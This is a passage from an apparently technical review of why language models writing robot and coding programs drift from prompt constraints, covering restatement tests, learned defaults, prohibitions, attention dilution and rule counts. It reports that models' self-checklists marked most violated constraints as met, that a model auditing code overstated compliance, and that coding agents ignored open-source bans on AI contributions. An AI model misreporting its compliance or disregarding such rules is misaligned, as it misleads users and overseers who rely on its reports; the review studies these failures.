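**Reciting the fact.** The engineer might ask, "How tall is the 25 mL cylinder, in metres?" It is best to ask in a copy of the conversation, so that the answer doesn't enter the context for the code. Kruthof (2026) used this method in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*. Seven models wrote research proposals under fixed constraints and revised them in response to requests such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a copy of the conversation.

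The final restatements were 97.3% accurate, but many proposals did not fully meet the constraints. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs with a correct restatement but a constraint not fully met ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. In most of these cases, the proposal stretched a constraint rather than clearly violating it. Still, human raters found outright violations in 36.6% of the proposals they checked from the runs with such requests, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn.

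A model that recites a constraint correctly hasn't lost it, but the other four failures are still possible, because a direct question points the model to the constraint in a way that a request for code does not. Kruthof makes the same point about the proposals. The model could recite the constraints when asked, but that doesn't show how much weight they had while it was writing. A small trial with coding tasks did not establish that the pattern carries over to code. In that trial, Gemini Flash-Lite already fell short of the constraints in 19 of 20 runs with a single request and no revisions.

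The engineer can detect a rule that the model states but doesn't carry out by asking for the relevant facts and rules at the top of the same answer as the code. This may also change the code, so it is partly a remedy. Asking the model whether it complied is less useful. In Kruthof's study, the models' closing checklists included 229 constraints that the judge considered stretched or violated. The models marked 223 of them as met and flagged none as broken.

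**Changing the value.** If the list gives the cylinder's height as 17.3 cm instead of 15.5 cm, a model that uses the list should write 0.173. The test is much more informative if every place in the prompt that gives a size has a different, unusual number. Suppose the list gives the beaker's radius as 5.7 cm and the worked example has 0.083. If the program contains 0.057, the model used the list, and if it contains 0.083, the model copied the example. If it contains 0.0285, the model probably halved the listed value, while 0.065 would suggest that the number came from outside the prompt. Running this test on the pouring task would distinguish most of the explanations that Chen and Huang left open, and anyone could still do so with LLaMA-2 because its weights are available.

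Renaming the objects can help show whether a learned default is causing the errors. A model may have a default for a 25 mL graduated cylinder but almost certainly has none for "vessel K4", so if the errors disappear, the default was probably responsible. All the objects need names in the same style, because a single odd name would be easier to find in the list, which could also reduce errors. The names must change everywhere, including in the robot's function library, or the program will fail because they don't match.

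Renaming can lower a model's score for reasons other than memorisation. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had memorised published specifications in TLA+, a language for specifying how computer systems behave, by replacing the names in each task with random strings. The share of correct answers fell from 28% to 18% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 9% to 7% for GPT-5. Most of that drop came from the grading, which required exact names that the task descriptions often didn't mention. When they graded behaviour instead, the drop shrank to about 3 points for Opus and zero for GPT-5. In two smaller models that they trained themselves, renaming also lowered scores on tasks the models had not seen, by 4.9 and 1.3 points, so unfamiliar names can make a task harder by themselves.

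That complication is less serious for the robot test. If a learned default causes the error, renaming should improve the code. An improvement is convincing evidence of this, because the difficulty of strange names would make the code worse. If the code doesn't improve, the default may still have been the cause, with the harder names cancelling the gain.

**Removing the contradiction** from the pouring prompt means correcting the beaker's label, making the example agree with the list and giving every length in metres. If the errors then become rare, the model had probably been misreading the prompt. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) did the reverse and added contradictions to short Python problems. GPT-4's share of correct programs fell from 73.8% to 6.7% on one set of problems, although 95% of its programs still ran.

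Part of that fall comes from the scoring. Larbi and colleagues graded the programs with the tests for the original problems, so a program that followed the newly added half of a contradiction counted as wrong. GPT-4 is also an old model. Still, the result shows that a contradictory prompt can greatly reduce measured success while producing almost no error messages.

### What error classifications reveal about causes

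Few studies run tests like these. Most sort the finished programs by what is wrong with them, as Chen and Huang did. *RoboInspector* (2025) has categories for output that is not usable code, steps in an unreasonable order and actions beyond the robot's physical limits. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* separates invented variables and objects from unsupported function calls and code that can't run. These categories help an engineer decide what to check for, but any of the five failures could cause errors in most of the categories.

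*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) makes a more principled distinction between code errors and hallucinations, based on whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing what it is based on. A wrong loop bound can be repaired this way, so it is an error, but a call to a library that doesn't exist is a hallucination. The paper adds that ordinary tests may not reveal when a model inserts a plausible but wrong constant, or ignores a constraint while claiming to satisfy it. The distinction helps identify a hallucination but doesn't explain why the model produced it.

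RoboEval, the benchmark in *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*, went further in 2023. It had 16 tasks, each worded in five ways, and every model wrote 50 programs for each wording. A simulator ran the programs and sorted the failures into three classes:

| Class | What happened | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python error | The program crashed or ran out of time | An undefined variable, an endless loop |
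| Robot execution error | The program ordered an impossible action | Going to an invented room, picking up an object while holding another |
| Task completion error | The program ran but did not do the task | Speaking in the wrong place, ending in the wrong place, skipping a room |

The paper presents these as causes of failure. They explain why the robot didn't finish, but not why the model wrote the program that way. The same mistake can fall into two classes. Many tasks included the instruction "Come back and tell me", and programs often failed to save the robot's starting location before it left. Some of these programs then delivered the message in the wrong place, which is a task completion error. Others sent the robot to an invented room, which is an execution error.

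Comparisons between prompts give more useful evidence about causes. Tasks that named the destination, as in "return to the mail room", did not have the same problem. This suggests that the vague wording caused it, but naming the destination also means the program doesn't need to save a location, so the models may have understood "come back" and failed to carry it out. Changing "ask" to "inquire" seemed to make some models less likely to call the robot's `ask` function, which is better evidence of sensitivity to wording because the task stayed the same.

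RoboEval also tested whether models did badly on some tasks because they lacked common sense, such as knowing which snacks are savoury. It rescored the programs on the common-sense requirements alone, ignoring others such as visiting every office. Most scores rose, so a lack of common sense was not the main problem.

Tang's classification names causes, including "default bias" and conflicts between constraints. It assigns them by fixed rules, based partly on the kind of task and constraint, so the labels are repeatable but still inferred from the code. In one of the conflicts, the prompt required both a single file and a styling method that needs a separate file, so no model could have met both requirements.

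In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that described recent changes to Python libraries. They distinguish adopting an update from using it correctly. This distinction helps identify the cause of a failure, because a program that calls the new function with a wrong parameter has evidently used at least part of the prompt. Under their most helpful prompts, 195 programs did not properly adopt the update, and another 781 adopted it at least partly but failed to run. Of the programs that failed to run, 26.6% failed because of wrong parameters and 47.9% for reasons unrelated to the update.

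Among the 195 adoption failures, the largest category was omission, at 42.1%, in which the code leaves out what the update requires. Another 16.4% used only the old function that the update was meant to replace, and 12.3% mixed old and new. These categories do not reliably separate unused facts from overridden ones. In Ashik and colleagues' own example of omission, the prompt asked for NumPy's new function `unique_values`, and GPT-4o mini called the older `unique`. They suggest that the model fell back on what it had learned, which would make this an override.

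The program also stored its result in a variable called `unique_values`, which may be a trace of the prompt or just the obvious name for a list of unique values. Another model, GPT-5 mini, assigned the categories by reading the update and the finished code, which could not show whether the model had left the update unused or a learned default overrode it. The 42.1% is best understood as the share of adoption failures in which the code appeared to ignore the update, for either reason.

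## When learned habits outweigh the prompt

The finished code alone rarely shows whether a model failed to use the prompt or fell back on its learned default. To find out, researchers need to know what the model writes when the prompt doesn't specify the constraint. They can then add an instruction that contradicts that default and see whether the code changes.

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, did this for code. They first give the model $\mathcal{M}$ a bare query $q$, such as a programming problem. The answer,

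$$y_{PK} = \mathcal{M}(q),$$

counts as the model's parametric knowledge, which is their term for its learned default, whether or not the answer is right. The researchers then write a context $c'$ that contradicts the answer and put it in front of the same query. The pair $(c', q)$ is a knowledge conflict.

The model's second answer counts as "parametric" if it matches the first answer, "conflicting" if it agrees with the new context, and "other" if it does neither. The label "conflicting" is confusing because it describes an answer that follows the prompt.

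Suppose the model solves a problem with Python's `sorted` function. The new prompt might then begin with a statement that Python has removed `sorted`. A program that still calls `sorted` counts as parametric, and one that doesn't counts as following the prompt. In another version, the prompt also includes a replacement called `new_sorted` that works identically, and the program has to use it instead of `sorted`.

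### Capitals, medallists and code

Bae and colleagues tested three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Besides code, they used two sets of factual questions and put a false statement, such as "The capital of [country] is [capital]", before each question. The table gives the share of answers that followed the prompt.

| Kind of conflict | 1B | 3B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World capitals | 47.7% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
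| Olympic gold medallists | 100% | 95.2% | 76.7% |
| Code, function removed | 5.1% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| Code, function replaced | 1.9% | 9.4% | 25.7% |
| Code, operator removed | 5.3% | 8.1% | 10.6% |

The larger models kept to their learned answers about capitals, with the 8B model giving its original answer 99.1% of the time. It changed its answers about Olympic medallists much more often, probably because its training data mentions most of them far less often than it mentions Paris. This suggests that some learned defaults are easier to override than others.

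On code, the effect of model size was reversed, and the larger models followed the prompt more. Bae and colleagues write in their introduction that larger models rely more on learned knowledge in code too, but their results table contradicts this.

The difference probably arises because avoiding a function takes more skill than accepting a false capital. A model can accept the capital by copying a word from the prompt, but to avoid the function it has to find another way to solve the problem, which a small model may not manage. Only 1.3% of the 1B model's programs both avoided the removed function and worked, compared with 14.1% of the 8B model's. A small model may therefore keep using a function partly because it can't find an alternative, not only because it has a strong default.

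In 82.6% of its programs, even the 8B model kept using the function that the prompt described as removed. This rate is high, but the prompt's description of Python was false, so disregarding it would have been correct. Most of the programs that kept the function also passed the original tests. One version of the prompt avoided the false description by presenting an imaginary language "like Python, except" for the change, but the published table combines its results with those of the other versions. Robot prompts are different because the model has no better source of information about what is on the bench.

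Bae and colleagues suggest that offering a replacement function may do more harm than good. This holds for the two smaller models, which produced a smaller share of programs that both complied and worked when they had a replacement. The 3B model's share fell from 11.1% to 4.1%. The 8B model's share was 14.1% with or without a replacement. It complied more often when it had one, but more of the compliant programs failed their tests, and another 13.8% of its programs used both the old and new functions.

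They also looked for signs of the conflict inside the models by training a simple classifier on the models' internal vectors for factual questions, then testing it on code. Its accuracy reached 80.65% at one layer of the 8B model, where guessing would give 50%. This is weak evidence, because the figure is the best of many layers and most of the others were close to 50%. If larger models do represent the conflict internally, "overridden" describes these failures better than "unused".

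### Real changes to libraries

Ashik and colleagues avoided false premises by using 270 real changes to eight Python libraries, all released after December 2023. Of these changes, 45 withdrew a function and recommended an alternative, 128 altered an existing function, and 97 added a new one. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini and ten open models with between 1.3 and 34 billion parameters, all with training data that ended before the changes were released. The models had to write a short program to demonstrate each change.

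Some prompts contained only a short description of the change. Others added the function's documentation, including its parameters and usage notes. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether each program had adopted the update at least in part. If it had, the researchers ran the program with the right version of the library.

| Prompt | Adopted the update | Ran, of those that adopted it | Adopted it and ran, of all programs |
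| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description only | 74.64% | 42.55% | about 34% |
| With documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | about 58% |
| With documentation, reasoning and self-review | about 95% | about 74% | about 67% |

The last column comes from adding up the published counts for each model. It is the most useful for engineers because the percentages in the column before it leave out every program that ignored the update.

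These figures reflect more than knowledge conflict. A model that has only a description of a new function has to guess its parameters, so many of the failures in the first row come from missing information. The 97 added functions do not contradict anything the model has learned, although it may know an older function with a similar name. Many of the programs that failed to run had faults unrelated to the update.

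The altered functions are better evidence of a learned default. They were the hardest of the three kinds, even though the model already knew the function and the documentation explained the change. With documentation, the models adopted 87.14% of these changes, and only 58.19% of the resulting programs ran. For withdrawn functions, adoption was 94.75%. When a function keeps its name, the old way of calling it remains a very likely continuation after the model writes that name. Under the best prompts, 43.4% of the failures to adopt an alteration were programs that called the right function but ignored the change to its parameters.

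In 63% of the cases where models didn't adopt a newly added function, they made up a function that doesn't exist.

In the last row of the table, the prompt required the model to reason about the documentation before writing its program, then check that the old function was absent, the new one had all its required parameters, no arguments were invented and the code was valid Python. If a check failed, the model had to write the program again.

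Ashik and colleagues report that this produced an 11.33% increase in the share of programs that ran. That is a relative increase, from 66.4% to about 73.9%, or about 7.5 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the self-review, and little came from the reasoning beforehand. The checklist also repeated the rule about the old function, so that reminder may explain part of the gain.

### Rules against the usual way of coding

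A model may also break a task's rules about how to write the code, even when it has all the facts. Tang gave models 12 programming tasks with six rules each. In every task, two of the rules went against the way Tang expected a model to write the code. One such rule required the model to examine source code using only text patterns, although Python has a ready-made parser for this. A script checked the finished code.

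Models followed 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of the opposing ones. Opposing rules accounted for 46 of the 47 violations in 247 completed runs. The format of the rules made no detectable difference. Compliance was 97.2% with compact tags such as `[!Y]NO_TW`, 96.3% with short phrases and 97.0% with full sentences.

The size of the gap depends heavily on two web-page tasks, which account for 36 of the 47 violations. In one, models failed to use the required styling method in 17 of 21 runs. That task also required a single file, which the method does not allow, so habit may not be the main reason. The other task was a scrolling list that draws only the visible rows, and models broke a ban on inline styles in 19 of 21 runs. Inline styles are a common way to position such rows, because the program calculates the positions as the user scrolls, so the ban ruled out an easy solution as well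 as opposing a habit.

Tang then tested Claude Opus, a leading model, on eight more prohibitions in tasks unrelated to web pages. Opus never broke seven of them. One of those seven was a ban on f-strings, a very common way to insert values into text in modern Python, so a strong habit doesn't always outweigh the prompt.

The eighth prohibition was on Python's `urllib` library, and Opus broke it in all nine runs. It wrote the network connection by hand, as the task required, but used `urllib.parse` to split up the web address. Tang suggests the ban's breadth may be part of the reason. Opus may have thought it covered only the part of the library that fetches pages, which would make this a misreading as much as a habit.

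Models also slightly overstated their compliance in this study. When Opus audited the finished code, it put compliance at 96.3%, while the script measured 95.0%. Where Opus disagreed with the script, it was too lenient 29 times and too strict 11 times.

A habit can extend to the whole method of solving a problem. In *ALGOBENCH*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) collected 300 programming-contest problems with known solutions and altered them so that the old solutions no longer worked. One such change is a larger input. A method that compares every item with every other takes about $2{,}000^2 = 4$ million steps for 2,000 items, which is fast enough. For 200,000 items it takes 40 billion, and the program runs out of time. The model has to account for the new limit and choose a different method.

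GPT-5.4 succeeded on the first attempt 92.3% of the time on the original problems and 55.8% of the time on the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 86.5% to 56.5%. Learned habits don't account for the whole drop in either model, because many of the altered problems are harder.

Song and colleagues sorted 400 failed programs written by GPT-4o, an older model, and found that 42.3% used the solution to the original problem. Another 21.8% were on the right track but too slow, and only 9.0% had ordinary bugs. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the original problems from 2020 but 63.8% of those from 2024, while its score on the altered versions hardly depended on the year. This suggests that it had learned solutions to some of the older problems during training.

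By an automatic measure, the newer models reused the old solution in a smaller share of their incorrect programs, 19.2% for GPT-5.4 and 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. The same measure gives 19.7% for GPT-4o, less than half the manual figure, so it may miss many cases.

Song and colleagues also added the most similar original problem to the prompt. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 55.8% to 70.7%, but the share of its incorrect programs that reused the old solution also rose, from 19.2% to 27.5%. A worked example in a robot prompt may have the same two effects, since it shows the model how to do a similar task and gives it something to copy when the new task is different.

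### Why prohibitions are hard

A prohibition is the most direct kind of knowledge conflict, because people usually forbid what they expect the model to do. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how the strength of the learned default affects the chance of a violation. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___", and told it not to use that word. The model answered each prompt 16 times.

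Rana's measure of the default, called semantic pressure and written $P_0$, is the probability that the answer begins with the forbidden word when the prompt contains no prohibition. The 40,000 answers gave this formula for the probability of a violation:

$$p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76 \cdot P_0), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a weak default and a strong one, the formula gives

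$$P_0 = 0.1:\quad p = \sigma(-2.674) \approx 0.06, \qquad\qquad P_0 = 0.9:\quad p = \sigma(-0.466) \approx 0.39.$$

The formula therefore predicts that a word the model would otherwise use 90% of the time will still appear in about 39% of its answers after the prohibition. In the data, violations rose from 5% of answers where $P_0$ was below 0.2 to 44% where it was 0.8 or more. The formula describes averages, and individual prompts vary widely around them.

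To see what distinguishes violations from successes, Rana compared prompts with equally strong defaults. Where $P_0$ was at least 0.8, the prohibition lowered the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.90 in the successes but only 0.19 in the violations. Some difference is inevitable, because violations are by definition cases where the word stayed likely. The question is where in the model the two groups begin to differ.

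The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27. Each layer applies attention, then a feed-forward network that transforms each token's vector on its own. Rana took the vector after each layer and calculated which word the model would produce if it stopped there. The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero in both groups until about layer 22, then rose in both. In the successes with a strong default, it peaked around layer 25 and ended at 0.22, while in the failures it kept rising and ended at 0.86.

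Both parts of the last layer contributed to the difference between the failures and the successes. A model gives every word a score before it calculates probabilities. The feed-forward network added 12.4 to the forbidden word's score in the failures and 9.7 in the successes. Attention lowered the score, but by less in the failures (0.8) than in the successes (1.2).

Rana then tested whether the late layers carry the prohibition's effect. At the point where the model starts its answer, Rana replaced the vector after one layer with the vector from a run without the prohibition. Up to layer 17, this changed almost nothing. After layer 27, it raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 in the successes, because it removed the suppression. In the failures, the same replacement at a late layer lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the prohibition had, on average, made the word more likely.

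The early layers may still matter, because if someone replaces a vector there, later layers can recover the prohibition from where it appears in the prompt.

Rana found that the model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. This pattern has been proposed as a sign of priming, in which naming a word makes the model more likely to use it. But because the pattern is slightly more common when the model obeys, it can't explain why the model disobeys. The first version of Rana's paper did not compare failures with successes.

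A better sign of priming is whether the prohibition raised the forbidden word's probability. It did in 27.2% of the failures and 12.8% of the successes, so priming seems to occur but explains a minority of failures. In another 39.9% of the failures, the prohibition lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to prevent the failure. In the rest, it made little difference. Bae and colleagues also found that maps of their models' attention did not reliably match the answers, so seeing that a model attended to a rule is poor evidence that it will follow the rule.

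Rana tested one small model giving one-word answers, which is limited evidence about robot programs. In Rana's task, obeying the prohibition also means giving up the best answer, whereas a program can usually do the job in another permitted way. The finding most likely to apply to robot programs is the link between how strong a default is and how often the model violates the constraint.

### Do learned defaults explain the pouring errors?

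Models may have learned typical sizes for laboratory glassware and a pattern of moving the gripper above a container before doing anything with it. Either default could have caused problems in the 2023 pouring experiment, but this is an inference, because Chen and Huang did not report running the prompt without the size list.

Learned defaults do not convincingly explain most of the wrong sizes. Graduated cylinders differ from one maker to another, and few programs in the training data probably contain their heights in metres. A model's default for the height of a 25 mL cylinder is therefore probably weak, more like its knowledge of Olympic medallists than of capitals. Models usually followed the prompt when their defaults were that weak, yet almost every program in the first round contained a factual error.

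The one printed example is inconclusive because its cylinder has a realistic volume but its beaker does not. The size lines in the worked example are still at least as good an explanation.

The model may also have been worse at using the list without having memorized any particular wrong number. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 introductions from Wikipedia articles, replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, and asked nine models the same questions about both versions. When the changes affected the answer, all nine did worse at reasoning about the invented version, but their wrong answers were rarely the real-world ones. Unfamiliar material can evidently cause errors even when the model isn't repeating a memorized answer.

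Moving above the container is a more plausible default. Programs that pick things up and put them down often move the gripper above the target before lowering it, which keeps it clear of other objects. Models were probably trained on many such programs, but the `pour` function belonged to one laboratory, and they had only a short description of it.

Even so, the first-round prompt had no rule against moving above the beaker, so a model that did this was following its default where the prompt gave no instruction. That movement was therefore not a knowledge conflict in Bae and colleagues' sense.

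In the second round, the prompt conflicted with this habit because Chen and Huang told the models not to make the movement and just to call `pour`. The models mostly followed the prompt, and physical errors became rare. Rana advises against naming a forbidden action, but the instruction still seems to have worked. It also told the models what to do instead, which is probably important. However, Chen and Huang also added a sentence about putting the cylinder back, and the error counts don't separate the effects of the two changes.

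An engineer could test for learned defaults directly by following Bae and colleagues' first step. To measure the default for the sizes, the engineer could delete the size list and the worked example and ask for twenty programs. If the heights cluster around the same wrong values as before, a learned default is probably responsible. If they are scattered, the model has no firm default, and the errors must have another cause. For the movement, the engineer could remove the added sentence and count how many of twenty programs go above the beaker. A count of 18 would suggest that a one-line prohibition may not be enough.

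### Do newer models still do this?

Most of these results come from small or old models, and newer ones follow prompts much better, especially when the prompt contradicts a simple fact. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false sentence's answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. Even for the best-known third of the subjects, both models did so 98.7% of the time. By contrast, Llama 3 8B had accepted a false capital in 0.5% of cases.

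The learned answers still had some influence, however. In another version of the test, the two models first answered each question from memory and then saw the contradicting sentence in the next turn. For the best-known subjects, they followed the sentence only about 71% of the time. Something similar could happen if a model writes a robot program with the wrong height and the user then supplies the right one, because the first program is still in the conversation. This is a guess, since Jeripity Venkata tested only factual questions.

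Newer models still struggle with rules that conflict with their habits. Claude Opus broke the `urllib` ban every time, and GPT-5.4 sometimes reused solutions that no longer worked. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) describes a more basic habit, finishing the job. It tested whether coding agents, models that edit a project's files and run commands by themselves, follow the rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions. Every agent complied when told to run checks or disclose that AI had written the code. But GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, withdrew none of 30 prohibited contributions. A weaker model on the same software withdrew two.

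A rule for a robot can have the same form, such as "if the beaker is not at its marker, do not pour". By analogy, a current model will probably copy a height of 15.5 cm correctly but may be less reliable at following a rule that requires leaving the task undone.

The newest of these results, from *ANCHOR* (2026), covers rules for changes to existing software. Claude Opus 4.8 scored best, meeting 70.1% of the individual rules but meeting all of them in only 19.0% of tasks. *ANCHOR* doesn't separate rules that oppose a habit from other rules, so it is unclear how many failures come from learned defaults. A task with many rules also gives a model more chances to break one.

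## How length, number of instructions and reasoning affect a constraint

Length, the number of rules and reasoning can each affect whether a model obeys a particular rule, and many studies change two of them at once. A task with many rules usually has a long prompt, and a model that reasons before it answers makes the context even longer. The effect of length has the simplest proposed explanation, attention dilution.

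### The shrinking share of attention

An attention head has a fixed total of weight to share out, so each new token leaves less for the others. Suppose a rule takes up 20 tokens of a 1,500-token prompt, and a head attends uniformly, which means that it gives every token the same weight. After the model has written $t$ tokens, the rule's share is

$$\frac{20}{1500 + t}.$$

The rule stays in the context, but its share of the text falls from 1.3% when the answer begins to 0.8% after 1,000 tokens and 0.02% after 100,000.

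Training makes attention heads weight some tokens more than others. If a head scores each token of the rule 5 points higher than every token outside it, the softmax gives each rule token $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much weight as each other token. The rule then gets a much larger share of the attention than it would if attention were uniform.

| Tokens written so far | Uniform attention | Rule scores 5 points higher |
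| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.3% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 2.8% |

A head that scores the rule highly can therefore keep it prominent through a whole program. The rule's share of attention still falls eventually, and keeping it at 67% after 100,000 tokens would require a gap of about 9.2 points instead of 5. The example is also optimistic because it assumes that nothing else in the context scores well. Other heads may give the rule less than a uniform share. Some concentrate on recent tokens, and some put a lot of weight on the first token whatever it is, which is called an attention sink.

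### How fast the prompt's trace fades

A token's share of attention is an unreliable guide to its influence. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the influence more directly. (The title refers to the physics result that a black hole keeps almost no trace of what formed it.) Xiang gave a model two different prompts, $x$ and $x'$, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the model's internal vectors, or hidden states, at the same point in that text. The size of the difference is

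$$\delta_l(t) = \left\| h_l^{x'}(t) - h_l^{x}(t) \right\|.$$

Here $h_l^{x}(t)$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, $t$ tokens into the shared text, when the prompt is $x$. The double bars mean vector length. Since everything after the prompts is identical, any difference must come from the prompts. Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset.

The offset shrank roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$. If a model spread its attention evenly over a long text, the prompt's share would shrink with an exponent $\alpha$ of 1. Beyond the first layers, trained models had exponents of about 0.55 to 0.7. At 0.6, the offset falls to a quarter of its size when the text becomes ten times longer, whereas at 1 it would fall to a tenth.

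The trace fades more slowly than dilution alone would predict, partly because of what Xiang calls relay. A later token that attends to the prompt absorbs some of its information, and tokens after it can pick up that information without attending to the prompt themselves. Networks with random weights relay a great deal, and their exponents were only about 0.2 to 0.5. Training weakens relay, so trained models lose the trace faster than untrained ones.

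A bigger difference between the prompts had a bigger effect, but that effect faded about as quickly. In a late layer of Pythia-160m, a small research model, the exponent describing how quickly the effect faded was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed in one word.

Xiang also proved an upper limit on the offset in the final layer, for a class that includes most current language models:

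$$\delta_L(t) \le C_L\, \frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t}.$$

$P$ is the length of the longer prompt, $L$ is the number of layers, and $C_L$ depends on the model's weights. The $t$ in the denominator grows faster than the logarithm, so the limit approaches zero as $t$ increases. If two prompts are followed by the same text, the model's next-token predictions therefore converge. The proof assumes that the hidden states don't come too close to zero before the model rescales them. Xiang checked this assumption only on the texts used in the experiments.

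The theorem has no practical bearing on today's prompts because its limit becomes informative only when $t$ is much larger than $P e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, the median gap was 17 to 18, which puts that threshold at hundreds of millions of tokens for a 20-token prompt. Xiang acknowledges this and treats the exponents as measurements that the theorem does not predict.

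The requirement that the later text be the same matters for robot programs because the model's own output can carry information forward. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text after 512 tokens, with 81% to 84% accuracy, but could no longer detect a one-word change in the prompt. A program that begins with `cylinder_height = 0.155` likewise keeps the height where later lines can use it. Code that obeys a ban on a function contains no such record of the ban, so bans may be more prone to dilution than facts.

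Xiang's models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the shared text came from Wikipedia articles unrelated to the prompts. Those prompts don't help a model predict the articles, whereas a prompt that gives a beaker's height helps it write a line of code that uses that height. The exponents therefore describe how fast a prompt's background influence fades, not whether a model can still retrieve a fact when the task requires it.

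### Turning attention back to the instruction

If dilution makes the trace fade, cancelling the dilution should preserve it. Xiang tested this by raising the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grew with the logarithm of the text's length. In the late layer of Pythia-160m, the full boost cut the exponent from 0.65 to 0.25 but also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16.1%. Half the boost cut the exponent to 0.48 and raised perplexity by only 2.6%. When Xiang applied the half boost to the text just after the prompt instead, the exponent barely changed, to 0.63.

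The boost also made the models follow the instruction more often. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. With the half-strength boost, the share of answers entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. However, this larger model also discussed the instruction itself in the second half of more answers, up from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of that increase occurred because Xiang forced the model to keep writing after it had finished its story.

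The result was weaker in conversations. Without a boost, 78% of conversations stayed in French over eight turns, compared with 84% and 91% under two mild boosts that grew with length. Constant boosts of the same average strength did about as well, at 84% and 88%. With 32 conversations per condition, all of these differences could be due to chance. Extra attention to an instruction seems to help, but the boost apparently doesn't have to follow the dilution curve.

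The conversation test follows up an older observation called instruction drift. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that models followed their system prompt less and less over a few rounds of dialogue, which they attributed to decaying attention. Earlier, in *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information better when it was at the beginning or end of a long context than when it was in the middle.

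Later findings complicate both ideas. In Kruthof's study, models could still restate constraints that their proposals had strayed from, so a model can drift from a constraint without losing access to it. Xiang found that attention to the prompt in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B followed the dilution curve on average, but varied from about 30% above it to 30% below it as distance increased, probably because of how the model encodes position.

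### More rules in the same prompt

Adding a rule makes a prompt longer, so an experiment on the number of rules has to control for length. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) controlled for it using problems that each model had already solved. They took five features of the model's own correct answer, such as its length or a keyword in it, and added them to the prompt as rules. The model's original answer had therefore already solved the problem while following all five rules.

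When rules were added to the prompts, many models failed problems they had solved before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 92.6% of the coding problems it had previously solved, but GPT-4.1 mini solved only 50.8%. Qi and colleagues also reworded some maths prompts to make them as long as the prompts with rules, without adding any rules. With the longer wording, six models still solved between 92.6% and 97.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with between 86.5% and 91.3% with the rules.

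In four of the six models, the effect of length is about half as large as the total loss with the rules, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible. Part of this effect is an artefact of using only problems that the model had just solved, because a change of wording could then lower the score but never raise it. The rules still lowered the score further than length alone did in all six models.

Adding constraints can make models worse at a task even when they follow most of the constraints. When Qi and colleagues required between 1 and 16 keywords in solutions to maths problems, eight models included more than 94% of the keywords on average but solved 84% of the problems. Accuracy fell as keywords were added, mostly over the first five. A robot program could similarly use only permitted functions and still spill the liquid it was meant to carry.

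How often a model obeys a rule also depends on the kind of rule. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) introduces MultiCodeIF, which sorts rules for code into nine categories. The table shows how often six models obeyed a single rule from each category.

| Category | Example of a rule | Average compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | Use the pandas library | 73.6% |
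| Code context | Use a method from the code supplied | 71.3% |
| Exemplar | Follow the example code | 58.8% |
| Algorithm | Use divide and conquer | 54.7% |
| Scenario | Write for a programming contest | 52.3% |
| Coding style | Name variables in `snake_case` | 51.8% |
| Data structure | Keep the list to 100 elements | 49.3% |
| Interface | Return a list | 46.8% |
| Code quality | Make the code readable | 33.0% |

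The averages include two small models, which almost never met the code-quality rules. Scripts checked some categories and GPT-4 Turbo judged others, so differences in grading may also affect the ranking. A robot prompt's list of permitted functions is closest to the environment category, but an instruction to use pandas is easier to follow than an instruction to use only pandas.

MultiCodeIF also has tasks with up to four rules about data structures. GPT-4o met every rule in 54.5% of tasks with one rule and 18.8% of tasks with four. This looks like a collapse, but meeting four rules at once is harder even if each one is no harder than before. If GPT-4o had met each rule independently 54.5% of the time, it would have met all four in only

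$$0.545^4 \approx 8.8\%$$

of tasks. It did better than that because its successes tended to occur together in the same programs. Compliance with individual rules is a better measure of interference, and it fell from 54.5% to 42.4%. Even this drop could partly mean that the added rules were harder.

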